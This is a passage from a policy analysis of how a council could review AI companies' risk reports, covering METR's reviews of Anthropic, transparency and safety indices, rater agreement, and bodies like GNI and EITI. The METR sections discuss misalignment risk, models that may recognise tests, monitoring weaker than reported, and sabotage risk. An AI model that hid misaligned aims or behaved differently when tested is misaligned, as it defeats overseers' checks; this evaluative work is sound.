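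The second company is a telecoms operator that builds customer services on another company's model. It answers that its AI services follow group-wide rules on risk. The department in charge of a service assesses the risks at the planning stage and again before launch, and the legal and security departments check these assessments. An ethics committee examines any service that the department in charge rates as high-risk.

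**Completeness.** The developer names two hazards and identifies who does the testing, but relies on links to explain the method. The council would need a rule for linked material, and a reasonable one is to count a linked page only if the company identifies the relevant passage. Under that rule, the developer's answer is partly complete. The operator's answer is also partly complete, because it describes who approves a service and when, but not how anyone tests it.

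**Comparability.** The developer's answer is about models, and the operator's is about finished services that rely on one. A reader can compare them on two checklist items, the stage at which reviews take place and the roles involved, and the operator gives more detail on both. That doesn't show that the operator is more careful, since it may have reviewed a chatbot that answers questions about phone bills. The developer's answer is better compared with those of other developers.

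**Adequacy.** For the developer, a biosecurity specialist would want to know what the testers tried, how long they had, how much the model helped them, and what result would have delayed the release. The specialist can form a view if the system card covers all this, but the verdict is "cannot tell" if it covers only part. For the operator, a specialist in testing customer-facing software would ask whether a caller could get the service to reveal another customer's details, and whether anyone on the ethics committee has the skill to find out. The verdict is again "cannot tell", because a chain of approvals can be thorough on paper without including any technical tests.

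**Accuracy.** The council could not verify either answer from public text. It might find partial support for the developer's answer if an outside testing group had published its own account of the same model. To verify the operator's answer, it would need a sample of completed assessments, ideally including one that the ethics committee had sent back.

At this point the council could not say which company manages its risks better, or whether either does it well. Short answers to four specific questions could tell the council more than another 20 pages of general description. It might ask the developer how many days outside testers had with the final model and what finding would have stopped the launch. It might ask the operator who tests a finished service and when a test last led to a change.

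### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has come closest so far to providing an outside assessment of adequacy, having reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. It takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

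METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The third claim is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims about its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its actual training and its tests. It states each in weaker terms, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

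A reviewer can examine an argument in this form more closely than a short answer in the OECD's questionnaire would allow. Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are fairly independent. If each independently halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. If all four relied on the same kind of test, they might do little more than halve the odds once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the claims at the same time.

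Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but their conclusions stayed the same.

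The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A council with the same expertise but only the public version would presumably have judged the monitoring to be stronger. So even a long, detailed public report can give specialists the wrong impression of whether a company's safety measures are adequate.

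An earlier review shows why a council should judge a company's conclusion separately from its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how the model was used. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A single grade for the report could not have shown both that the conclusion was correct and that the argument for it was poor.

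METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed employees. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, as ETV Bharat reported.

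The public could check much less of this work. METR wrote a companion report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish their evidence partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

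These reviews are only a partial model for a council. METR is a single specialist organisation with no seats for governments or companies, it reviewed sections of a 186-page document, and Anthropic had agreed to cooperate. Most organisations on the OECD's register have written nothing comparable, and few could host a team of investigators for weeks.

### From intake to publication

A council's review of a single report could go through the following cycle, some of which METR has already tried out.

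At intake, the council's staff would save the report and every page it links to. They would record whether the organisation develops frontier models, builds on other companies' models or only uses them. They would also send the report to two readers who have no stake in the organisation. For a frontier developer, at least one reader should have technical knowledge of the main hazards.

The two readers would then independently give a verdict on each test in the checklist and note the sentence in the report that supports that verdict. Neither should see the other's notes before finishing, because a second reader who knows the first verdict will tend to defer to it. Afterwards, they would compare results and list the points on which they disagree or cannot tell.

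That list would become the questions to the company. METR's experience suggests this step matters a great deal. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked the company more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. The evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included internal documents, written replies and staff interviews. A council without confidential access could still ask questions and publish the replies, which anyone could then test for adequacy.

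The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not to approve the verdict. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2026, when it agreed to let METR publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Companies will sometimes improve a weak answer once they have seen the questions. This is a good result, but it can obscure what they first said. METR faced this problem in May, when it expected Anthropic to revise the report under review. METR published its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers refer to the original. A council could do the same, so that readers see both the company's first answer and what it added under questioning.

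The published review would give a verdict for each test, the company's reply and any disagreement that the reviewers could not resolve. It should also identify verdicts that depend on material the public cannot see. For its November review, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted parts.

The workload looks manageable for the first two tests. If two readers each spent one day on every report, the 35 reports filed under version 2.0 by the end of November 2026 would take 70 working days, plus time for questions and replies. Assessing adequacy would take longer, and a council of part-time members could not repeat METR's 11-week process for each of 35 organisations. It would have to choose a few reports for closer study, most likely those from frontier developers.

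### Measuring whether reviewers agree

If two competent readers often reach different verdicts on the same answer, the verdict depends on who reads it. A council can measure how often readers disagree, because the review cycle already produces two independent readings of every report. For example, two readers might each judge 50 answers, using only two verdicts for simplicity.

| | Reader B: adequate | Reader B: not shown to be adequate | Total |
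|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: adequate | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Reader A: not shown to be adequate | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

The readers agree on 24 + 16 = 40 answers, or 80%. This overstates their consistency, because they would sometimes agree even if they gave verdicts at random. Reader A chose "adequate" for 60% of the answers and Reader B for 56%, so by chance they would both choose it 0.60 × 0.56 = 33.6% of the time and both choose the other verdict 0.40 × 0.44 = 17.6% of the time. The total agreement expected by chance is therefore 51.2%.

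Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the readers could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.59 counts as "moderate", although the cut-offs are arbitrary. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.36 to 0.82, so the council should not read much into a small change from one year to the next.

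Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers get the same verdict, which is likely for completeness. Suppose both readers pass 45 of 50 answers, both fail one, and they split on the other four. They agree on 92%, but chance agreement is about 89%, so kappa falls to 0.29. The readers have done no worse than in the first example, but there were too few failures to show whether they can recognise one. The council should therefore publish the table of verdicts along with kappa. If it uses many readers in changing pairs, it would need a related measure such as Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for several readers and missing verdicts.

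The council could also use the pattern of disagreement among readers to identify its cause. If readers from companies regularly pass answers that readers from civil society fail, while pairs from the same group mostly agree, the groups probably differ on what counts as good enough. More training for readers would not fix that, so the council would have to settle the standard openly. If disagreement is spread evenly across all pairs, the checklist is probably too vague.

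Two readers can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they have the same training. To test for this, the council could include a few invented reports with deliberate faults, such as a safeguard that would fail or a planned team described as if it already existed. It could then count how many faults each reader finds.

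## Should a council score or rank companies?

On 3 June 2025, at the University of Tokyo, Ema and colleagues showed companies in the Hiroshima scheme draft criteria for evaluating their reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers' paper does not list the criteria, so it is hard to tell whether participants objected to that particular ranking or would have objected to any ranking.

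Many companies argued that nobody should score or rank HAIP reports without considering differences in business model, according to a later presentation by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*. For example, a ranking based on public text would place a company that shares its test results only in contracts below a consumer company with identical safeguards. Ema and colleagues also thought simplistic scores could weaken the incentive to take part, which might lead companies to leave.

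Companies were open to some comparison. Business at OECD, which represents business to the OECD, welcomed a common reporting format in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) because the format could make companies' risk measures comparable. It also stressed that companies report at their own discretion.

The researchers largely sided with the objectors, concluding that a report should earn "credit for transparency efforts". Eight days after the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues told an OECD workshop that auditors, rating agencies and the media should treat reporting as a public good, not as a measure of which company is better. They also cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Under a ranking, companies would improve whatever it counted and neglect the rest.

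They still wanted someone to check that the reports were true, but thought audits might belong in a separate scheme. In their July presentation, they proposed that AI safety institutes and international bodies help companies write accurate reports, that public authorities and courts act against deceptive claims, and that journalists, academics and civil society look for false ones.

This is probably a fair account of what companies would accept. But the paper mentions no customers, investors or campaigners at the meeting, and a ranking would help them most.

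### The case for scores

Few outsiders will read hundreds of pages of company answers, but a score is easy to read. Bogen and her co-authors argued that without one, companies with strong practices gain little from reporting. Companies also lose nothing by giving weak answers, because those earn the same OECD listing as good ones.

People who score AI companies have hoped that competition would push the companies to improve. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, scored companies against 42 safety policies that the UK government had collected, hoping to encourage a "race to the top". No company met more than 82% of the policies. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers who launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, also hoped, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, that comparison with competitors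 would motivate companies to disclose more.

Ranking Digital Rights, a project that has scored telecoms and technology companies on users' rights since 2015, provides some evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the project by Kogen, who reviewed internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the scores gave campaigners information that was easy to understand and newsworthy. This shows that scores help outsiders apply pressure, but not that the companies then behaved better.

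### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The index was still in its third edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

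The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, and made some stricter. Under the old rules, for instance, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Some of the decline was real, though. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

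The index gives the clearest evidence that companies respond to scores. Each company saw its draft score before publication and could reply. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose 9.71 points, from about 31 to about 41. In 2024, companies had published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A council that sent companies its draft verdicts could expect some of the same effect, though these gains were in disclosure and may not have made any model safer.

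The worry about volunteers also has some support. Fourteen companies submitted reports to the index in 2024 and only seven in 2025. Microsoft declined to take part and Anthropic submitted nothing, although both had filed Hiroshima reports that spring. But the 2024 reports came after a first edition that had already ranked companies, so ranking alone did not keep them away. Companies that declined gave other reasons. One did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. The last reason is weak, since the three highest scorers all focus on business customers.

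An index can score a company that doesn't take part. Wan and colleagues compiled public information on six companies that had not submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI. A council that read only Hiroshima reports could not do this, so a company could avoid its verdict by not filing. Departures are therefore a more serious threat to such a council than to an index.

All five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking would improve the worst reports more than the best ones.

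### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on safety practices as well as disclosure in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, organized it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew. They could weigh the indicators in a domain as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

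| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Best domain grade | Worst domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F |
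| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | D- | F |

The average score is 1.27, just below a D+. Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade than before, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, a gap one reviewer could easily have closed, so its nearly stable score looked like a decline.

Companies' response to this index is less clear. In December 2025, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it "a win for transparency" that five companies had answered the institute's survey. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had responded to earlier editions, did not. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't reply either.

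High rankings did not stop companies from weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute reported that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The grades can't show whether the companies would have retreated further without the index.

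The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume official reports are truthful, and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its choice of indicators is also open to dispute. For example, one indicator in the information-sharing domain records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, but someone could run a careful safety programme and disagree with that statement. A council with company and government members would have to negotiate over every indicator of this kind.

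### Scores against public promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House, mostly in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed up only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

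These commitments are loosely worded, so they resemble the Hiroshima Code of Conduct more than the transparency index does. Two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of their first judgments, and the team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording and uncertainty about how a promise applied to each company. For example, it was hard to say what would count as advancing privacy.

The scores also hid differences in what companies do. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies got points only because they made no models that generate them. The other eight averaged 84%. A council would need a "not applicable" verdict that neither raises nor lowers a score.

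The study does not report whether any company changed its conduct after seeing its score. Its main recommendations were that governments write specific promises, aim them at the right companies and require evidence the public can check.

### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Finance has been rating companies on hard-to-measure conduct for much longer. Rating agencies score firms on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and investors use the scores to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the 924 firms that all six had rated in 2014.

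The correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

A credit agency estimates the chance that a borrower will default, which is a clear event. An ESG agency has to decide what good conduct is before it can measure it. Berg and his co-authors sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three sources:

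- **Measurement (56%).** Agencies used different indicators for the same thing. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope (38%).** Agencies covered different topics, such as lobbying.
- **Weight (6%).** Agencies disagreed about how much each topic should count.

They also found a "rater effect," in which an agency that scored a firm well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An expert who admires a company's research could make the same mistake when grading its governance.

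A council whose members represent different interests would probably spend many meetings arguing about weights. Among ESG rating agencies, though, settling the weights would have removed very little of the disagreement. Agreeing on what evidence counts for each item would matter more. Two council readers would probably agree more often than two ESG agencies, because they would be working from the same report while the agencies use different data.

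AI ratings show signs of the same problem. IBM came first in the transparency index but scored 53%, exactly average, on the White House commitments. OpenAI led on the commitments but placed in the middle group for transparency. The studies measure different things, so both results can be right, but a customer who saw only one could be misled. Ratings are more dependable at the extremes. The transparency index and the AI Safety Index both put Mistral and xAI near the bottom. Berg and his co-authors also found that ESG agencies rarely gave opposite verdicts on a firm.

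Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against a single official method for ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that firms could manipulate. They would rather have competing raters improve their methods. Their argument is a good reason for a council not to present its own score as a definitive measure of a company's safety.

### Options short of a ranking

A council could publish judgments without putting companies in order. Each option below loses something that a ranking would provide.

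| Option | What readers learn | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on minimum content | Whether the report answers the questions | Differences between companies that pass |
| Maturity levels by theme | Where a company is strong or weak | A single answer about the company as a whole |
| Comparison within groups | How a company compares with similar ones | Comparison between groups |
| Unranked written findings | The reasons for each judgment and how certain it is | Quick comparison and much of the publicity |

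A **pass-or-fail test of minimum content** would work best for checking whether a report is complete. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five summaries of training data that developers had published under the EU's AI Act. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary by March 2026, so there was nothing to assess. A council would have the same problem with companies that published no report. Once a company passed, it would also have no reason to write a better report, and it might advertise the pass as proof that its systems were safe.

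**Maturity levels by theme.** A council could give each company a level on each of the questionnaire's seven themes, somewhat as reviewers of countries' money-laundering controls publish separate ratings for different requirements. The levels might be "nothing reported", "planned", "in use" and "tested by outsiders". Separate levels would show differences that an overall grade hides. In the AI Safety Index, for example, Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks. But anyone could average the seven levels and publish a ranking. Most reports also lack the evidence a company would need to reach the top level.

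**Comparing companies only within groups of similar companies** answers the objection about business models most directly. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Ranking each group separately would keep a gap like that from deciding a company's place. But the groups would often be small, and companies would argue about which one they belonged in.

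A council could publish unranked written findings that describe what each company does well, what it leaves out and what the reviewers could not tell. This format would suit judgments of adequacy, which often take a paragraph to explain honestly. It would also keep most of what is useful in scoring. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median. A council could publish those practices and name the companies that use them without giving total scores. However, journalists would have less to report, and a company with a weak review could quote only the favorable part.

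A council should probably publish a mixture of a pass or fail on completeness for every report, written findings by theme for the frontier developers, and a list of large developers that have not reported. This would put some pressure on companies that report poorly or not at all, without claiming more precision than the evidence allows. Outsiders would still publish rankings, as they do now. The AI Safety Index already counts whether a company has filed a Hiroshima report. But outsiders would have better evidence, and a company that disliked its grade could point to the council's reasons.

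## What have councils of companies and civil society achieved in other fields?

A council with company members needs those companies' cooperation, unlike an index, and this affects what it can see and how hard it can press them. Three bodies have worked under this constraint for years. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) reviews how technology companies respond to government requests for user data or censorship. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) compares what oil, gas and mining companies pay governments with what the governments receive. Under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, online platforms report what they do about false and misleading content. None of the three reviews AI safety, so their record is only evidence of how this type of body tends to work.

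### The Global Network Initiative

In the 2000s, technology companies faced accusations of complicity in censorship and breaches of privacy in China and elsewhere. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) was launched against this background in 2008, according to *Global Network Initiative* (2017), a profile by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studies such bodies. In 2024, GNI had 106 members, comprising companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), investors and academics.

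Under the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, the board has up to 13 seats: six for companies, three for NGOs, two for academics, one for investors and one for an independent chair. To rule on a company's compliance, put it under special review or expel it, the board needs two-thirds of its full membership (nine votes when every seat is filled) and at least half of each group. The six company members therefore can't clear a company on their own, and the other seven can't punish one without at least three company votes.

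In GNI's process review, assessors examine a company's policies, such as who decides on a government request and when staff must refer one to senior managers. They then look at about eight case studies to see whether the company followed those policies. A large company may get thousands of government requests in the same period, and GNI warns that the sample is too small to support conclusions about all of them.

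GNI assessments draw on much richer evidence than the Hiroshima reports contain. GNI accredits a pool of assessors, mostly law firms, auditors and consultancies, who spend up to six months reading internal documents and interviewing staff. The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) reports that assessors held 114 interviews at 11 companies and examined 88 cases in the 2021/2022 cycle. When they couldn't have a copy of a secure document, they sometimes read it on an employee's screen. NGOs, investors and academics suggest cases, and 68 of the 88 responded to their suggestions. If the company and the assessor leave out a suggested case, the assessor has to explain why.

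Companies still control a good deal of the process. Each company chooses its assessor from the pool and pays the fee. It may draft its own assessment, which the assessor must then verify. It can withhold information because of secrecy laws, legal privilege, users' privacy or trade secrets, and it can remove confidential material before the report reaches GNI's reviewers. Under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), assessors must say whether they saw enough to do the job, but they may not tell the reviewers anything the report leaves out. All assessors in the 2021/2022 cycle said they had seen enough.

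GNI keeps the full assessments confidential and publishes only a summary for each company, the board's decision, and case studies that are mostly anonymous. This confidentiality is sensible, because a government that learned how a company resists its demands could adjust them. But it means outsiders cannot check the board's judgment.

GNI is also slow. It published the results of its 2021/2022 cycle in October 2023, two years after the period they covered ended. For the next cycle, it spread the assessments over several years and gave the first review to a committee open to any member that meets its conditions. Aung (2025) promised in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* that the annual reports for 2025 and 2026 would include the outcomes. In July 2026, the latest of GNI's *Annual reports* was still the one for 2024. An AI developer can replace its main model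 several times during a review on that schedule.

A company that does poorly must first write a corrective action plan. If that fails, the board can put the company under special review for 120 days, extend the review, and finally expel it. An expelled company can reapply after two years. But the board found all three companies compliant in its first cycle, all five in 2015/2016 and all 11 in 2021/2022.

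A rigorous board could still pass every company, because companies that expect to fail probably don't join and the standard is deliberately modest. The board asks whether a company is making a "good faith effort" to apply the principles "with improvement over time". GNI prefers this to a fixed rating that would soon be out of date. But customers and investors can't use the verdict to tell companies apart if every company gets the same one. The recommendations probably matter more. Companies must report back to the board on them within a year, and GNI publishes only some of them.

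There is some evidence that GNI changed what companies do. Human Rights Watch (2014), which sat on GNI's board, said the first assessments showed that companies had developed far more systematic ways of resisting censorship. In one case, a government asked a company to block search results for a news story. The company asked for the legal basis, got no answer, and did not block the results. We cannot know whether the company would have done the same without GNI.

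Outside scores are also favorable but have the same weakness. The Global Network Initiative's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* reports that GNI members took the top seven places for governance in that year's Ranking Digital Rights index. Membership may have improved their governance, or companies with good governance may have been more willing to join.

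### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, helped write GNI's founding principles over two years of negotiations. It resigned in 2013, after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

EFF complained that US law stopped GNI's companies from telling other members how the government had interfered with their security, but it did not accuse the companies of lying. It was no longer willing to put its name to joint statements with companies that could not speak freely. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would find weaknesses that a government had secretly created.

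The first assessments, published a few months later, supported part of this argument. The assessors could not examine national security requests in the United States, because companies were not allowed to disclose them. The board still found the three companies compliant, based on the cases the assessors could see.

Human Rights Watch took a different view of the same gap and stayed. It proposed that assessors judge what they could observe, such as whether a company challenged gag orders in court, protected its services by technical means, or lobbied for changes in surveillance law. This is a good partial solution, because assessors can credit a company for fighting secret orders without reading them. But they cannot learn this way what the company agreed to do under an order it never fought.

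Two more members left in 2016. Sarah Labowitz and Michael Posner, who ran a business and human rights centre at New York University, thought GNI was admitting telecoms companies before it had dealt with its own weaknesses. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, called for a "credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies and thought the members had too little interest in discussing one. Human Rights in China, a founding member, left on friendlier terms. HRIC (2016) praised GNI's policy work and said it would put its resources into other ways of addressing the problem.

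Even a few departures like these hurt GNI, because its credibility comes from having critics on the board who could object. Each critic that leaves makes the next favourable verdict a little less convincing. However, EFF and Human Rights in China both said GNI had done useful work, and its membership has kept growing.

### The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

Oil and mining companies pay governments large sums in taxes, royalties and fees, and in many countries citizens had no way to find out how much. The British prime minister Tony Blair announced the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in 2002 to publish these payments. More than 50 countries now take part. Each sets up a national group of government officials, companies and civil society organisations to decide what the country will report and oversee the work. An international board with members from the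 same three sectors sets the rules, supported by a secretariat in Oslo.

The central method is reconciliation. An independent administrator asks companies what they paid and government agencies what they received, and compares the two. Suppose a company reports royalties of $100 million and the ministry reports $92 million. The administrator asks both for receipts. Often the cause is an accounting difference, such as a payment booked in the wrong year or converted at a different exchange rate. If nobody can explain the $8 million, the administrator says so in the report, and people in the country can ask where the money went.

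Reconciliation can't find money missing from both sets of books. Neither set will include a bribe paid abroad or the public's loss when an official sells a licence too cheaply. The EITI has therefore widened its rules to cover licences, oil sales by state companies, contracts, and the real owners of the companies that hold the rights. Many countries now also publish data continuously through government systems, which gives them less reason to repeat the full reconciliation every year.

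Country reports are public and name companies and amounts, so outsiders can do much more with them than with GNI's summaries. The EITI then reviews each country in a process called validation, which covers whether the data are complete and whether civil society can take part freely. The board publishes the result and can set deadlines for improvement, or suspend or remove the country.

In 2009, Azerbaijan became the first country that the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) declared compliant. Its government later froze the bank accounts of NGOs and restricted their foreign funding, which made it hard for civil society members to do their job in the national EITI group. The EITI board downgraded the country in 2015 and suspended it in March 2017, and Azerbaijan withdrew the next day.

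The board was willing to lose a member with a prominent place in its history over that member's treatment of critics, not the quality of its payment data. GNI's board has not shown the same willingness. But Azerbaijan did not come back into compliance, and leaving had limited consequences for the country. In October 2017, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a $500 million loan for a pipeline to carry Azerbaijani gas.

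The United States left the scheme as a reporting country in November 2017, when the government said that US law was not compatible with the EITI's rules. The American reports had been incomplete from the start because several large oil companies had declined to disclose their income tax.

Researchers have studied the EITI's effects more than those of most voluntary schemes, and they disagree about corruption. *Breaking the resource curse* (Corrigan, 2014) found that the economic damage associated with natural resources was smaller in EITI countries and that their governments made better policy, but it found little effect on corruption or democracy. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, 2017) found that mineral-rich countries tend to become more corrupt over time, and that EITI membership appeared to give them some protection.

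In *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (2016), Sovacool, Walter and colleagues compared the first 16 compliant countries with their own past and with other countries. On most measures, including corruption, the 16 did no better after becoming compliant than before, and no better than the other countries.

Nobody can count bribes, so these studies mostly use surveys of how corrupt a country appears, and a country might look worse for a while after publishing embarrassing figures. Countries also choose whether to join. A reforming government that joins may have reduced corruption anyway, and a government that wants loans may join and change nothing.

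The evidence on revenue is even weaker. National audits have found underpayments, but publishing a figure is at most the first step toward recovering the money, which only a tax authority or a court can collect.

Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017) sorted the EITI's goals by ambition in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* They concluded that the EITI had done best at establishing itself and making disclosure normal, less well at informing public debate, and worst at improving people's lives. This order is plausible for any disclosure scheme, because each goal depends on the ones before it and on people outside the scheme.

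### The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation

The EU's code is the closest of the three to the Hiroshima process, because in both, companies sign up to a voluntary list of commitments and then fill in a standard form about them. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and groups from the advertising industry signed the first version in 2018. The European Commission assessed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly and lacked shared definitions, which made their reports hard to compare.

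A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Its 34 signatories included platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and civil society groups. They agreed to set up a permanent taskforce, which the Commission chairs. Media regulators, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers, also take part. The taskforce updates the code and the form as technology changes, but it does not grade the reports. A review council might update the Hiroshima questionnaire in a similar way.

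The form pairs each request for a description with a request for numbers. For example, Meta had to outline its policies against disinformation in adverts, link to the relevant public pages, and then report "quantitatively" on what it did to enforce each policy. The first Hiroshima reports rarely included figures like these. Large platforms report twice a year, and all the reports appear on a public website.

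Figures do not settle the matter, however. Meta (2026) stated that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. A reader can't tell whether Meta got better at finding fake accounts or people made more of them. Meta's estimate that fake accounts rose from about 4% of daily users to 5% over the same period is more useful, and suggests that the problem grew slightly. Both measures are worldwide, although the code covers Europe, and only Meta can check them.

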